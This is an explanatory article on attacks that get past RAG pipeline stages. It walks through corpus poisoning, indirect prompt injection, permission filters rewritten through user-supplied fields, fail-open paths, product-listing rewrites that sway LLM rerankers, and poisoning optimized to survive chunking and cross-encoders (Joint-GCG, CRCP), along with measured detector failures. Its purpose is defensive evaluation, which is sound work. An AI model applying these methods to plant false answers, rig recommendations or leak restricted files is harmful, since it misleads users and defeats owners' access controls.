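# Bypassing Reranking and Filtering Stages in Retrieval-Augmented Generation

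## How multi-stage retrieval works and three ways past a stage

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers a question using documents that a search system has fetched for it. Without retrieval, the model can draw only on its training data, which goes out of date and doesn't include a company's internal files. A team at Facebook AI Research introduced RAG in 2020, and it has since spread to customer support, workplace search and medical question answering.

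Most retrieval-augmented generation systems search in stages. A fast search picks candidates from the whole collection, filters remove those that the user isn't allowed to see or that look malicious, a slower model re-scores the rest, and the language model writes its answer from the few top passages. Each stage narrows what the next one receives, so it can also act as a safeguard. The safeguard fails, and the stage is bypassed, when a planted falsehood scores well enough to pass or when a confidential file reaches someone by a route that has no filter.

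### One question, from index to answer

In an invented example, a company's assistant searches two million passages of policies, support tickets and meeting notes. An employee asks it whether she can carry unused holiday into next year.

Long before a user asks a question, the system cuts every document into chunks, passages of perhaps a few hundred words, which it stores and searches instead of whole documents. Mu, Hu and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that very large chunks scatter the model's attention, while very small ones break up the meaning of the text. If a cut falls between the sentence that allows five days of carry-over and the sentence that excludes fixed-term staff, the search can find the rule without its exception. An embedding model then turns each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get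 vectors that lie close together.

When the question arrives, the same kind of model turns it into a vector too, and the retriever returns the chunks with the nearest vectors. This is called dense retrieval. BM25, an older method, scores chunks by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight. Hybrid retrieval runs both methods and merges the two lists. Microsoft's *search relevance overview* for Azure AI Search lists hybrid search followed by a reranker as one of two main strategies for good results.

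The next stage is filtering. A permission filter compares the label on each chunk with the employee's rights and drops, for instance, a draft redundancy plan that also discusses unused holiday. Other filters check where a chunk came from or look for signs of hidden instructions. An application can apply a permission rule before or during the search (pre-filtering) or to the search results afterwards (post-filtering), and the Spring AI and ChromaDB cases show why the order matters. The search software may not provide any of these checks. *TriShieldRAG* (2026), a study of layered defences, points out that a library such as FAISS, which only finds nearby vectors, does not track who owns a document or who may add one, so the surrounding application has to enforce both.

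The reranker then compares each remaining candidate with the question. The usual kind is a cross-encoder, a model that takes the question and one passage together as a single input and outputs a relevance score. Some systems instead prompt a general language model, called an LLM reranker, to put the whole list in order. Retrievers favour overall similarity of meaning, whereas rerankers, according to *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026), favour passages that are coherent on their own and answer the question directly. The chunk with the five-day rule would therefore rank above a chunk that discusses holidays for a page without answering the question.

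Finally, the application puts the best chunks into a prompt with the question, and the language model, or generator, writes the answer. Nouyep, Salva and Puys (2026), in *A Security Meta-Model for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, draw two trust boundaries, one where outside documents enter the store and one where retrieved passages enter the prompt. The second boundary is weak. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) describes how applications usually treat all retrieved text uniformly when they assemble the prompt, so a command hidden in a chunk reaches the model in the same form as legitimate text. Security researchers call this attack indirect prompt injection.

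How many chunks get through depends on the candidate depth, n, which is the number the reranker receives, and the context size, k, which is the number the generator receives. k is never larger than n. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can It Reach the Generator?*, set n to 10 and k to 5 in their experiments on product search. Production settings are often deeper. An example in Elastic's *Semantic reranking* documentation reranks a window of 100 candidates and sets a minimum score of 0.5, and *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) puts the usual range at 50 to 1,000. The letters vary between papers (Nie and colleagues write k for the candidates and m for the chunks the generator receives), so readers comparing results have to check which cut-off a figure refers to.

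The system excludes chunks at two cut-offs, n after retrieval and k after reranking. The reranker itself only reorders chunks, and the cut at k then discards the ones it ranks too low. With n at 10 and k at 5, a harmful chunk that the retriever ranks eleventh never reaches the reranker, and one that the reranker ranks sixth never reaches the generator. If a designer sets k equal to n, the reranker can still move a harmful chunk down the prompt but can no longer keep it out.

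### Why the work is split

Having a strong model read the entire collection for each question would be the most accurate approach, but it would take too much computation. *The Embedder's Dilemma* (El Assadi, Muennighoff and Lee, 2026) explains the differences between search methods by how many documents a model reads jointly with the question. An embedding model reads none jointly, because it processes each document once, in advance, so searching for a new question only requires comparing vectors. A cross-encoder reads one document at a time with the question, an LLM reranker reads the whole shortlist at once, and a language model can take the whole collection into its prompt. Joint reading can't begin until the question arrives, so the system must repeat it for every question.

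Across 37 tasks, El Assadi and colleagues found that the best language model and the best embedding model scored almost the same, 77.6 and 77.2 out of 100, but running the benchmark cost about $154 with the language model and $0.11 with the embedding model. They could have the model read every document only in collections of 82 to 415 documents. The employee's two million passages are far too many for that method.

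Reranking a shortlist can recover some of the lost accuracy. On BRIGHT, a benchmark of searches that require reasoning, an LLM reranker raised a strong embedding search's nDCG@10, which rewards placing relevant results high in the first ten, from 22.3 to 35.1. On BEIR, where searches depend mostly on similarity of meaning, the embedding search alone scored 63.1, while the best combination with a reranker scored 60.3. A reranker can therefore make an ordinary search slightly worse, so a team may have a good reason to leave it out.

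Working retrieval systems narrow the candidates in stages, using more computation on each candidate as fewer remain. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes a typical production search system in which keyword-style retrieval cuts millions of candidates to about 1,000, a light model cuts those to about 50, and a large cross-encoder ranks the rest. *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence* (2025) describes a system with fewer stages that answers questions from the clinical guidelines of NICE, the British health-guidance body. Its cross-encoder processes only the top chunks, to limit computation.

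The generator costs even more. Dallaire (2025), in *Practical RAG Evaluation*, put the cost of reranking 50 candidates at $1.25 per thousand questions and that of having GPT-5 read ten passages at $6.25 per thousand, at November 2025 prices and 500 tokens a passage. The generator therefore costs 25 times as much per passage as the reranker, which is why designers keep k small and let n grow. In the same study, adding a reranker raised the share of the available good passages that made the top ten from 0.592 to 0.835. The test used only 50 questions and a language model graded the passages, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

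Reranking also takes time, and published figures disagree on how much. *Spectral Retrieval* (2026) estimates about 30 milliseconds for the first search and about 800 for a cross-encoder on 100 candidates, against a target of roughly 200 for all of retrieval. Its estimates come from operation counts and published throughput, not direct measurement. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* gives 10 to 50 milliseconds for 50 documents, which is at least eight times faster per document. In both sources the cross-encoder is the slow part, so it is the first thing an engineer shortens or skips under load.

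A reranker cannot recover a document that the retriever failed to return. Retrieving more candidates (a larger n) does not always help. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Cross-Lingual Retrieval* (2025) notes from earlier work that reranking 20 good candidates can match or beat reranking 100. The reranker's dependence on the retriever also helps defenders, because a malicious chunk that misses the first n is excluded even if the reranker would have scored it highly.

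All these reasons concern relevance, cost and speed. Designers add a reranker to improve answers, so any protection it gives against hostile text is a side effect. Permission filters, by contrast, exist to exclude documents, and one may be the most important stage in the system even if it doesn't improve the answers.

### Three ways past a stage

Content can get past a stage by satisfying its rule, even when the stage works as designed. Corpus poisoning, which means placing documents in a searchable collection to change answers, works this way. Mu and colleagues reduce it to two conditions: the planted text must be close enough to the target question for the retriever to return it, and once in the prompt it must mislead the generator into overriding what it learned in training. A reranker adds a condition between these two, because the text must also look like a good answer when the reranker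 evaluates it more closely.

To do this, an attacker must be able to add a document, which many collections freely allow. *TriShieldRAG* gives the example of anyone who can edit a shared wiki page or upload to a crowd-sourced collection. An attacker can also post on forums or web pages that the system collects automatically. *Towards Trustworthy Retrieval Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (2025) treats as realistic an attacker who can write to the store but cannot read or delete other people's documents, like a user with an upload button. The attacker in *ToxicRAG* (2026) adds a single document per target question and uses no knowledge of the retriever's or generator's internals. The experiment assumes write access and does not establish whether any particular deployment would allow it. A collection to which two trusted editors add documents by hand is a much harder target than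 a crawl of the public web.

This attack works better when the attacker knows more about the system. A white-box attacker can use the models' internals to compute which changes of wording would raise a document's score, while a black-box attacker has no access to those internals. Nie and colleagues mainly assume an attacker between the two, who has open-source models of the same family as the victim's and practises on them.

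A request can alter the stage's rule if it supplies part of the filter. In the holiday example, the permission filter needs the employee's department. If the application reads the department from her signed-in session, she can't influence it. If it copies the department from a field that her browser sends, she may be able to supply a different one. If it builds the filter expression by joining pieces of text that include her own, she may be able to supply text that the database interprets as part of the rule. The filter then runs without error but enforces the wrong condition, even if all the documents are genuine.

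An ordinary user who can't add documents could do this, and so could another tenant, meaning another customer whose data is in the same shared index. A tenant has more to gain, since the filter is often all that separates one customer's files from another's. Ordinary users can also do more than their limited access suggests. *Highlight & Summarize* (2025), which proposes a defence against users who try to misdirect a RAG application, assumes a user who already knows every document in the collection, may ask anything and sees every reply. It also assumes that the owner has inspected all the documents and found them trustworthy, which rules out poisoning. *ToxicRAG* makes roughly the opposite choice, with an attacker who plants documents but cannot change the question. Success against one of these attackers is therefore little evidence that a defence would stop the other.

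An application may also skip the stage entirely. It may return a stored answer without searching again, or continue with the unranked list when a reranker times out. An agent, a model that can call tools on its own, may start a second search through a tool that lacks the first one's checks. Engineers call a system fail-open if it continues without a failed stage, and fail-closed if it stops. Fail-open is often sensible for a stage that only improves relevance, because the employee gets a slightly worse list of passages about holidays instead of an error message. If a permission filter fails open, she may be shown the redundancy plan.

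This can happen without an attack. An ordinary user who asks at the wrong moment can receive another person's material and may not notice. Someone who knows of the path can use it deliberately. Another tenant whose documents are in the same index can gain by reading what the missing filter would have hidden, or by planting text that appears in other customers' answers.

*RAG Security and Privacy* (2025) sorts adversaries by two other properties, their access to the model and their prior knowledge of the data, which gives four types ranging from an "unaware observer" to an "aware insider". This classification suits attacks that extract data from a model. Whether a person can get text past a stage depends more on what they may write to the collection, which documents they may read, and which parts of a request they control.

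Each kind of bypass needs a different fix. Better training of a classifier or reranker helps against content written to satisfy it, but not against the other two. If a user has rewritten a rule, the fix is to take the rule's parameters from a source the user cannot control. If a request never reaches the stage, the fix is in the routing. A team that sees a confidential passage in an answer and responds by tuning its filter may therefore leave the unfiltered path unchanged.

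Academic research on attacks focuses heavily on content. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classifies 64 attack papers by the point at which each attack first acts. In 42 of them the attack acts on the collection before any retrieval, and in only 5 papers the attack manipulates the query, the ranking or the retriever. By contrast, only 4 of the survey's 56 defence papers describe defences that work mainly at the collection. These counts don't measure how often each failure occurs in practice, because the survey searched scholarly databases, and evidence on altered rules and skipped stages tends to come from software advisories, product documentation and incident reports.

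### Rates that multiply, gaps that add

Suppose, with invented figures, that an attacker's document has a 0.8 chance of reaching the reranker's n candidates. Of the documents that get so far, half make the top k, and of those that reach the generator, 0.6 produce the answer that the attacker wants. The chance of success on one question is

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24.

The attack success rate, the share of target questions on which the attacker gets the intended output, is then 24%. An experiment that skipped the search and gave the document directly to the generator would report 60%, which is 2.5 times the true rate. End-to-end evaluation avoids this error by putting the altered document back into the index and running every stage. Yin and colleagues write this as a chain of implications, in which a document that shapes the answer must have been in the top k, and a document in the top k must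 have been among the n candidates. They then measured the survival rates for seven attacks.

The multiplication holds only if each rate describes the documents that passed the stage before. Written out, the product is

P(retrieved) × P(in the top k, given retrieved) × P(intended answer, given in the top k).

If a team measures its reranker on all the attack documents, including those the retriever would have dropped, it can underestimate how often retrieved attack documents pass the reranker. Documents that closely repeat the question may do well at both stages, so those that pass retrieval would also pass the reranker more often than the average attack document.

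Because the rates multiply, halving any one of them halves the result. Cutting the retrieval rate from 0.8 to 0.4 gives 0.12, and so does cutting the reranking rate to 0.25 or the generator's to 0.3. The defender can therefore work on whichever stage is easiest to improve. The attacker can add more documents. If five documents each had an independent 0.24 chance, at least one would succeed about 75% of the time (1 − 0.76⁵). Near-copies tend to succeed or fail together, so assuming independence overstates the attacker's chances, but copies can also crowd out honest text. *TriShieldRAG* notes that an attacker with as many matching documents as the retriever returns can fill the whole window, and that more than half that number gives them a majority.

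Unfiltered paths follow a different arithmetic. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a filter misses 1% of bad items, and that the application does not run it on 2% of requests. Everything bad gets through on those 2%, and 1% gets through on the remaining 98%:

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.0298, or 2.98%.

| Change | Requests without the filter | Filter's misses | Bad items let through |
|---|---|---|---|
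| None | 2% | 1% | 2.98% |
| Halve the unfiltered share | 1% | 1% | 1.99% |
| Halve the filter's error | 2% | 0.5% | 2.49% |
| Make the filter perfect | 2% | 0% | 2.00% |

Closing half of the gap reduces the total as much as a flawless filter would, to within a hundredth of a percentage point. For an unfiltered share u and an error rate e, the total is u + (1 − u)e, so halving u helps more than halving e only when u is larger than e. Most teams know e because they test their filter on labelled examples. To find u, they have to count the requests that never reached the filter, which its own records don't include. That count has to come from a log at the end of the pipeline, where the application can check whether each passage in a prompt is marked as approved by the filter.

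The formula also assumes that bad items are spread evenly across all requests. That may be true when they arrive by chance, but not when someone has found the unfiltered path. If that person can send every request down it, u is 100% for them, and the filter's error rate doesn't affect what they receive.

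## Seven ranking attacks followed through a whole pipeline

A seller who wants a shopping assistant to recommend her kettle usually controls only the text of her own product listing. Generative engine optimisation (GEO) is the practice of editing sources so that AI answers feature them. It ranges from honest rewriting for clarity to planting text that instructs the model what to recommend. Earlier studies reported success rates of around 80% for the strongest malicious attacks. Yin and colleagues ran seven such attacks through a full pipeline of retriever, reranker and generator and counted how many edited listings got past each stage.

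### Frozen context

Many of the earlier figures come from tests that begin after the search has finished. In *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026) took the ten products that Amazon's search returned for a query, added text to the description of the last one and gave all ten to a language model to rank. If the product did not rise far enough, their method, CORE, revised the text and tried again. With the best kind of text, the product reached the top three in 86.6% of trials and first place in 80.3%, averaged over four commercial models. Without the added text, the rate was 0%.

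In this set-up, which Yin and colleagues call frozen context, the experimenters always put the edited product on the list. In a working shop, the edited listing goes back into the index, and the retriever scores its new text against the query. Added sentences that sway the generator can also dilute the words that made the listing match the query. If the listing drops from eighth place to fourteenth and only the top ten go forward, the attack has failed, but a frozen-context test can still count it as a success.

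Harmless edits can have the same effect. In *SAGEO Arena*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found that four earlier GEO benchmarks all fixed the candidate documents in advance. They then built a test with about 171,000 web pages, BM25 retrieval, a cross-encoder and a generator, and rewrote pages in the ways that GEO guides recommend, without malicious content. Rewriting the body text brought only small gains at the generator and caused some pages to drop out of the retrieval results. Because the test used different data and a different kind of reranker, it independently supports the claim that editing a document can make it lose its place in the search results.

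### How the full test worked

The products came from ESCI, an Amazon dataset in which people labelled how well each product fits a query (exact match, substitute, complement or irrelevant). Yin and colleagues kept the 1,294 queries with at least 40 labelled products. From these they drew 200 queries for BM25 and 200 for a dense retriever, with 55 in both sets. With n at 10 and k at 5, the generator chose from five products and recommended three. Qwen3-8B, an open model with about eight billion parameters, served as both the LLM reranker and the generator.

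The attacks differ in how much access they need. The simplest needs no access to the model and adds the same fixed instruction to every listing, telling the model to treat that listing as the most relevant. Three others use a language model to write text, try it on the target system and revise it. Two are CORE's rewrites, one phrased as reasoning about which product to buy and the other as a customer's review. The third, TAP, explores a tree of possible prompts. The last three (RAF, SRP and STS) are gradient-based and need white-box access. They search for a short string of tokens, about 30 in this experiment, that makes the wanted output more likely.

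Each attack targeted products that the reranker had placed sixth or tenth before any editing. Only the top five go to the generator, so no target would have reached it without an attack. But every target was already among the ten candidates, so the test doesn't cover products that the retriever would not have returned.

After each edit, the researchers rebuilt the index and recorded three yes-or-no results. Retrieval survival means the edited listing is among the ten that the retriever returns. Reranking exposure means it is among the five that the generator reads. Generation success means its title appears in the generator's recommendations. The rates below are shares of all 200 targets, so a listing that drops out at one stage also counts as a failure at every later stage.

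### Two attacks by the numbers

These are the results under BM25 for products that started in tenth place. The last column shows generation success when Yin and colleagues froze the retrieval stage but still ran the reranker and the cut to five.

| Attack | Retrieval survival | Reranking exposure | Generation success | Success with retrieval frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning-based rewrite (CORE) | 91.0% | 62.5% | 48.0% | 44.5% |
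| Review-style rewrite (CORE) | 89.5% | 61.0% | 46.5% | 51.5% |
| TAP | 89.5% | 40.5% | 39.5% | 57.0% |
| Fixed instruction | 50.5% | 15.5% | 12.0% | 41.0% |
| RAF (gradient-based) | 78.0% | 4.0% | 2.5% | 1.5% |
| SRP (gradient-based) | 74.0% | 3.0% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| STS (gradient-based) | 66.5% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 2.0% |

Of 200 listings with the reasoning-based rewrite, 182 passed the retriever, 125 reached the generator and 96 were recommended. With the fixed instruction, the counts were 101, 31 and 24. The generator recommended about 77% of the listings that reached it under both attacks, so the difference in overall recommendation rates, 48% against 12%, arose at the retriever and the reranker.

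The 77% is also not far above chance. A generator that picked three of its five products at random would name any one of them 60% of the time, so these two attacks succeed mostly by getting the listing into those five. TAP's listings reached the generator less often than the CORE rewrites did, but the generator recommended 79 of the 81 that reached it.

The fixed instruction lost half its listings at retrieval because it adds text unrelated to the query. The reasoning-based rewrite instead repeats the shopper's query several times, which raises its retrieval score, particularly with the dense retriever. With the dense retriever, the rewrite's three rates were 98.5%, 72.5% and 59.0%, against 68.0%, 25.5% and 17.5% for the fixed instruction. On the 55 queries that both sets share, the reasoning-based rewrite was the only attack consistently affected by the choice of retriever.

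The fixed instruction also did worse at the reranker in the full run than in the frozen test. With retrieval frozen, 65% of its listings made the top five, but in the full run only 31 of the 101 survivors did. The listing's position may explain part of this. The frozen test always placed it last in the reranker's input, where this instruction works best on the reranker, while in the full run the retriever decided the position.

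On average, freezing retrieval overstated success by about seven percentage points with either retriever (28.5% against 21.4% for BM25, 31.5% against 24.0% for dense). It overstated success most for the fixed instruction and TAP and slightly understated it for the reasoning-based rewrite, although a gap of 3.5 points is only seven products out of 200. Freezing also reversed the order of the two CORE rewrites, putting the review-style text ahead.

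For products that started in sixth place, the overstatement nearly disappeared. The BM25 average was 34.3% with retrieval frozen and 32.0% in the full run, while the dense retrieval average rose from 31.4% with retrieval frozen to 34.1% in the full run. The reasoning-based rewrite reached 75.5% there. A listing just below the cutoff has fewer places to climb, and added text that matches the query may be enough to move it above the cutoff.

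### Why the gradient-based attacks failed

The three gradient-based attacks lost about a quarter of their listings at retrieval, because changing tokens can weaken the match with the query. The reranker then removed nearly all the rest. Under BM25, at most eight of each attack's 200 listings reached the generator, and between one and five were recommended.

Yin and colleagues attribute this to what the attacks optimise. The attacks search for tokens that make a generator begin its answer with the target product, given one particular prompt and one fixed list. The reranker has a different prompt and a different task, so a string tuned for the generator may not affect the reranker. The test favoured these attacks in one respect, because the researchers tuned them on the same Qwen3-8B that then did the reranking and generation.

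The explanation doesn't account for everything, because the attacks were already weak in the frozen test, with success rates of 2.0% or less under BM25. When the researchers gave the ten products straight to the generator with the edited one last, success was again only 1.0% to 2.2%, averaged over both retrievers. Since the strings in this set-up failed even when given directly to the generator, retrieval and reranking can't have caused the collapse, and the test provides little evidence about how a stronger gradient-based attack would fare in a full pipeline.

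The amount of text each attack could add may also matter. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's Last Choice*, argue that scores are not comparable when one method may only append a short string and another may rewrite a whole page, because the second has more freedom. The gradient-based attacks could add about 30 tokens, while CORE's examples run to several paragraphs. Some of the gap between 2% and 48% may come from the difference in permitted length rather than from how each method chooses its words.

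### What the reranker adds and the cut takes away

To isolate the reranker's effect on an attack, Yin and colleagues kept the ten retrieved products fixed, put the edited one in tenth place and compared three arrangements. In the first, the generator read all ten in their original order. In the second, it read all ten in the reranker's order. In the third, it read only the reranker's top five.

Adding the reranker raised the attacks' success at the generation stage by an average of 16.5 points. The average gain was 25.5 points for the fixed instruction, the two CORE rewrites and TAP, and 4.5 points for the gradient-based attacks. The four stronger attacks moved their product from tenth place to about third, and the generator tends to recommend products it reads early. All ten products go on to the generator, so the reranker removes none of them and can only help a listing that has fooled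 it.

Cutting the list to five lowered the attacks' results by 4.6 points on average, but the effect varied widely. The fixed instruction lost only half a point, because in this frozen set-up it usually pushed its product well inside the top five. TAP lost 17 points and ended below its result with no reranker. The reranker had often put TAP's listings between sixth and tenth, and the generator would still have recommended many of them if it had read them. Both results support keeping k well below n, but the average suggests that the cut alone does not make up for a reranker that attackers can sway.

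Frozen tests, the older practice of handing the list directly to the generator, don't always overstate success, because they leave out promotion by the reranker as well as the losses. When Yin and colleagues ran such a test with the edited product in tenth place, the two CORE rewrites each succeeded on about 30% of targets. In the full pipeline, the review-style rewrite succeeded on 47% and the reasoning-based one on 54% (averages over both retrievers). TAP went the other way, from 77.5% in the direct test to 40% in the full pipeline. Across all seven attacks the averages were almost the same, 21.9% and 22.7%, so a direct test can have a nearly correct average and still be badly wrong about a single attack in either direction.

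### Opposite preferences for position

The promotion matters so much because the reranker and the generator favour different places in the list. In a separate test, the researchers swapped the edited product and an unedited one between sixth and tenth place, leaving the other eight products where they were. They ran both versions of the list through the reranker and, separately, through the generator alone.

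Moving the listing from sixth place to tenth improved its results with the reranker in 13 of the 14 comparisons and made no difference in the other. The same move worsened its results with the generator in all 14. For products originally ranked tenth, listings with the fixed instruction reached the reranker's top three 31.2% of the time from sixth place and 66.2% from tenth. The reasoning-based rewrite, given directly to the generator, succeeded 39.2% of the time from sixth place and 30.5% from tenth.

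This reranker is therefore likely to favor a listing that the retriever ranks low, and it then moves that listing to where the generator is most likely to pick it. Both biases were known from earlier work on language models that read long lists, and the new finding is that one pipeline can contain both. A team could run the same swap on its own system without access to the model's internals. If the result changes a lot, the order of the input affects which documents get through, not just their content. Yin and colleagues measured the reranker's bias in a model that reads the whole list. A cross-encoder scores each document separately, so it has no list position to favor, but they did not test one.

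### Detectors

The researchers then tried to catch the edited listings with classifiers, scoring each by F1, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. Three off-the-shelf detectors, Llama Guard 4, Qwen3Guard and Prompt Guard 2, did poorly on the attacks that mattered most. On a test set with equal numbers of edited and clean listings, Prompt Guard 2 scored 95.6% on the fixed instruction and 80.6% on STS, which both contain obvious signs of tampering, but zero on the reasoning-based rewrite and 0.5% on the review-style one. The other two detectors scored at most 11.3% on either rewrite. Both rewrites resemble ordinary shopping advice and have few of the marks these detectors look for.

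Yin and colleagues then fine-tuned Prompt Guard 2, which had raised no false alarms, on pairs of edited and clean listings from 104 queries. Its average F1 rose to 96.9% on the balanced set. On a more realistic set, with about nine clean listings for each edited one, average F1 fell to 81.2%, and 29% of the model's alarms were false.

They attribute the false alarms to the larger number of clean listings, and their figures support most of that explanation. On the balanced set, the detector wrongly flagged about 2.7% of clean listings. At that rate, about 20% of alarms would be false in a set with nine clean listings for each edited one. The reported share was about nine points higher, which implies that the detector wrongly flagged about 4.4% of the clean listings in the second set. Real shops may have far fewer edited listings than one in ten. If one in a thousand were edited, a detector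 with the 4.4% error rate would raise about 46 false alarms for every correct one.

The fine-tuned detector also had an easy task because its training and test sets both contained all seven attacks, although they used different queries. Its high score shows that a small model can learn the patterns these attacks leave, but not whether it would notice a new kind of attack. The benchmark in *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (2026) is harder in this respect because it provides 36 examples of three attack methods for building a defence, then tests on 616 examples of seven methods, four of them new to the defence. Each example comes with a fixed list of ten documents, so the benchmark does not run retrieval. Neither evaluation tests attackers who rewrite their text after learning how the detector works.

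### Comparing rates between studies

Yin and colleagues tested only product search and one model family. Their listings contained only a title and bullet points, while a real shop can also use ratings, sales figures and other signals that a seller can't easily forge. The reranker and the generator were the same model, so text that influenced one was likely to influence the other, and a pipeline with two different models might block more attacks. The attacker also knew the query and tuned the CORE text to it, whereas a seller would want a listing to do well for many phrasings.

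The candidate depth of ten is also small. With 50 or 100 candidates, many of the listings that dropped out at retrieval would probably have stayed in, making the retriever a weaker filter. Irrelevant products also filled a quarter of the tenth-place slots in the sample but make up 15.5% of the original data, so the averages don't describe a typical mix of products. Because of these limits, the stage-by-stage pattern is more dependable than any single percentage.

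Which of the two CORE rewrites is stronger depends on the model and the set-up. *SCI-Defense* (2026) tested both against a ranker built on GPT-4o mini, mostly on Amazon products, with ten candidates in a fixed order. The target was in the top three for 16.5% of queries before the attack, 47.0% with the reasoning-based text and 66.7% with the review-style text. Yin and colleagues found the reasoning-based text stronger in the full pipeline, but when they froze retrieval, the review-style text was stronger, as it was in *SCI-Defense*. Jin and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Claude 4 responded more to reasoning, while Gemini 2.5 and Grok 3 responded more to reviews.

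In their October 2026 review, *Manifest-Assisted Retrieval in Artificial Intelligence Search*, Qian, Zhou and colleagues warn against ranking success rates from designs like these against one another. The review is mainly about llms.txt, a file that website owners can publish to guide AI systems to their pages, but it also sorts 15 studies by which stages each one measured directly, held fixed or left out. One benchmark put hostile text in front of GPT-4 and reported a 31.03% attack success rate. Another study sent 27,000 requests to nine AI search systems and found that they blocked 99.78% of the manipulated websites. The benchmark measured from the generator onward and the other study covered the whole search, so the results don't contradict each other, and the difference between them doesn't show which system is safer. Qian and colleagues call their review non-systematic, and a single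 reviewer chose the studies, so it is better as a guide to reading results than as a count of the evidence.

They recommend keeping the original set of targets as the denominator at every stage, and reporting both the cumulative rate and the rate among survivors of the previous stage. For the reasoning-based rewrite under BM25, the cumulative rates are 91.0%, 62.5% and 48.0%, and the rates among survivors are 91.0%, 68.7% and 76.8%. The cumulative rates show how often the attack works, and the rates among survivors show which stage lets it through. The rates among survivors suggest that the retriever is the weakest barrier, at 91.0%. The reranker, at 68.7%, stopped the largest share of what reached it.

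## Poisoned documents written to survive chunking and reranking

In the product-search test, the reranker stopped nearly every listing that carried a gradient-optimized string, but those strings targeted only the generator. An attacker who expects a reranker can also optimize the text to raise its reranking score, and in 2026 researchers working on corpus poisoning began to do so.

A poisoning attack on a question-answering system usually targets one question, for which the attacker has chosen a wrong answer. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2025) uses the two conditions given in the first section, that the poisoned text must be retrieved and must then influence the generator. Later attacks kept both conditions. In the black-box version, a language model writes a short passage supporting the wrong answer to influence the generator, and the attacker adds the words of the question so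 that the passage matches the question and is retrieved.

The two pieces can get in each other's way, because words that help with retrieval may weaken the passage as an argument. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Joint-GCG*, therefore optimise both at once. Their attacker has white-box access to the retriever and the generator and searches for a string of tokens to put into the planted document. At each step, gradients from the two models estimate which token replacements would raise the document's similarity to the question and which would make the wrong answer more likely. The models use different vocabularies and split text differently, so Wang and colleagues convert the retriever's gradients into the generator's units before they combine them:

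G = (1 − α) × G(generator) + α × G(retriever).

The search adjusts the weight α according to how securely the document holds its place in the retrieval ranking. With one planted document per question, the method improved attack success over earlier attacks by 5% on average and by up to 25%. Strings optimised on one generator also worked on models that the attacker had not used, with success rates of up to 57%. However, the optimisation has no term for a reranker.

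### How chunking breaks up a planted text

Both attacks also assume that the system stores the planted text whole. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Confundo* that many evaluations used documents so short that chunking never affected them. Chunking can split a longer document in the middle of the planted text, and an attacker who doesn't know the chunk size can't easily avoid this.

Suppose someone plants a page to make the holiday assistant from the first section say that staff may carry over twenty days. The page repeats the employee's question, cites an invented policy and then gives the number. If the system splits the page after the question, the first chunk repeats the question but doesn't answer it, and the second gives a number without mentioning holidays. The retriever may still return the first chunk because its vector is close to the question's, but that chunk doesn't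 contain the false claim.

A cross-encoder is likely to rank this chunk low anyway, because developers usually train these models on question-passage pairs that people have labelled by whether the passage answers the question. The chunk with the stray number would also rank low, because a reader can't tell what the number refers to.

Nie and colleagues call this problem retrieval granularity mismatch. The attacker optimises a whole document, but the system retrieves and reranks pieces of it. In their June 2026 study, they separate two kinds of failure. In chunk fragmentation, the attack's meaning is split between chunks. In reranking inconsistency, a chunk may be similar enough to the question for the retriever to select it, but the cross-encoder still gives it a low score because the attacker optimised it only for similarity. They built an attack, CRCP (Chunk-aware and Rerank-Consistent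 Poisoning), to avoid both failures.

### The signal retention rate

To measure fragmentation, Nie and colleagues divide the similarity between the question and the best single chunk by the similarity between the question and the whole document:

SRR = max s(question, chunk) ÷ s(question, whole document).

They call this the signal retention rate. If the whole document has a similarity of 0.80 and its best chunk has 0.60, the rate is 0.75. A rate near 1 means the attacker lost almost no similarity when the document was cut.

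Nie and colleagues took 100 planted documents per attack for Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, and cut them into chunks of 128, 256 or 512 characters. At 128 characters, the median rate was 0.807 for CRCP, compared with 0.319 for PoisonedRAG, 0.297 for Joint-GCG and 0.343 for RAG Paradox, a black-box attack from 2025. They put the threshold for reliably passing the reranker at 0.70. At 128 characters, every document from the three older attacks fell below that threshold, compared with only 7% of CRCP's.

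Those chunk sizes are small, at about 20 words for 128 characters and about 85 for 512, whereas many systems use chunks of a few hundred words. A short planted passage is much more likely to stay in one piece at normal sizes, so the 128-character result is unusually favourable to the defender.

PoisonedRAG's low figure is also hard to explain. A short factual question fits within 128 characters, and a chunk that contains the question should match it about as well as the whole text does, so the rate should be near 1. Splitting the question between two chunks would lower the rate, but that probably wouldn't happen in all 100 documents. The rate also doesn't fully predict what passes a reranker, because its formula uses only the retriever's scores. Joint-GCG had the lowest median of the four attacks, yet in the full pipeline it succeeded about twice as often as PoisonedRAG and RAG Paradox.

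### What the full pipeline did to older attacks

Nie and colleagues ran every attack in a simple system with only a retriever and a generator, then in one that also used chunking and a cross-encoder. These are the attack success rates on Natural Questions with GPT-4o as the generator.

| Attack | Retriever and generator only | With chunking and reranking |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG (black-box) | 88.20% | 13.25% |
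| RAG Paradox | 90.17% | 15.13% |
| Joint-GCG | 94.33% | 32.16% |
| CRCP | 92.81% | 92.19% |

The pattern was similar on two other question sets, HotpotQA and MS MARCO, and with five other generators. In the full pipeline, PoisonedRAG succeeded 12% to 17% of the time, Joint-GCG 27% to 37%, and CRCP 89% to 96%.

Nie and colleagues write in their discussion that the older attacks reached only 13–35% "under the comparatively less challenging retrieval-only pipeline", but their results for that pipeline range from about 84% to 96%. The lower range closely matches their results with chunking and reranking, so they probably attributed it to the wrong pipeline. The discrepancy matters because their argument depends on the contrast between the two pipelines.

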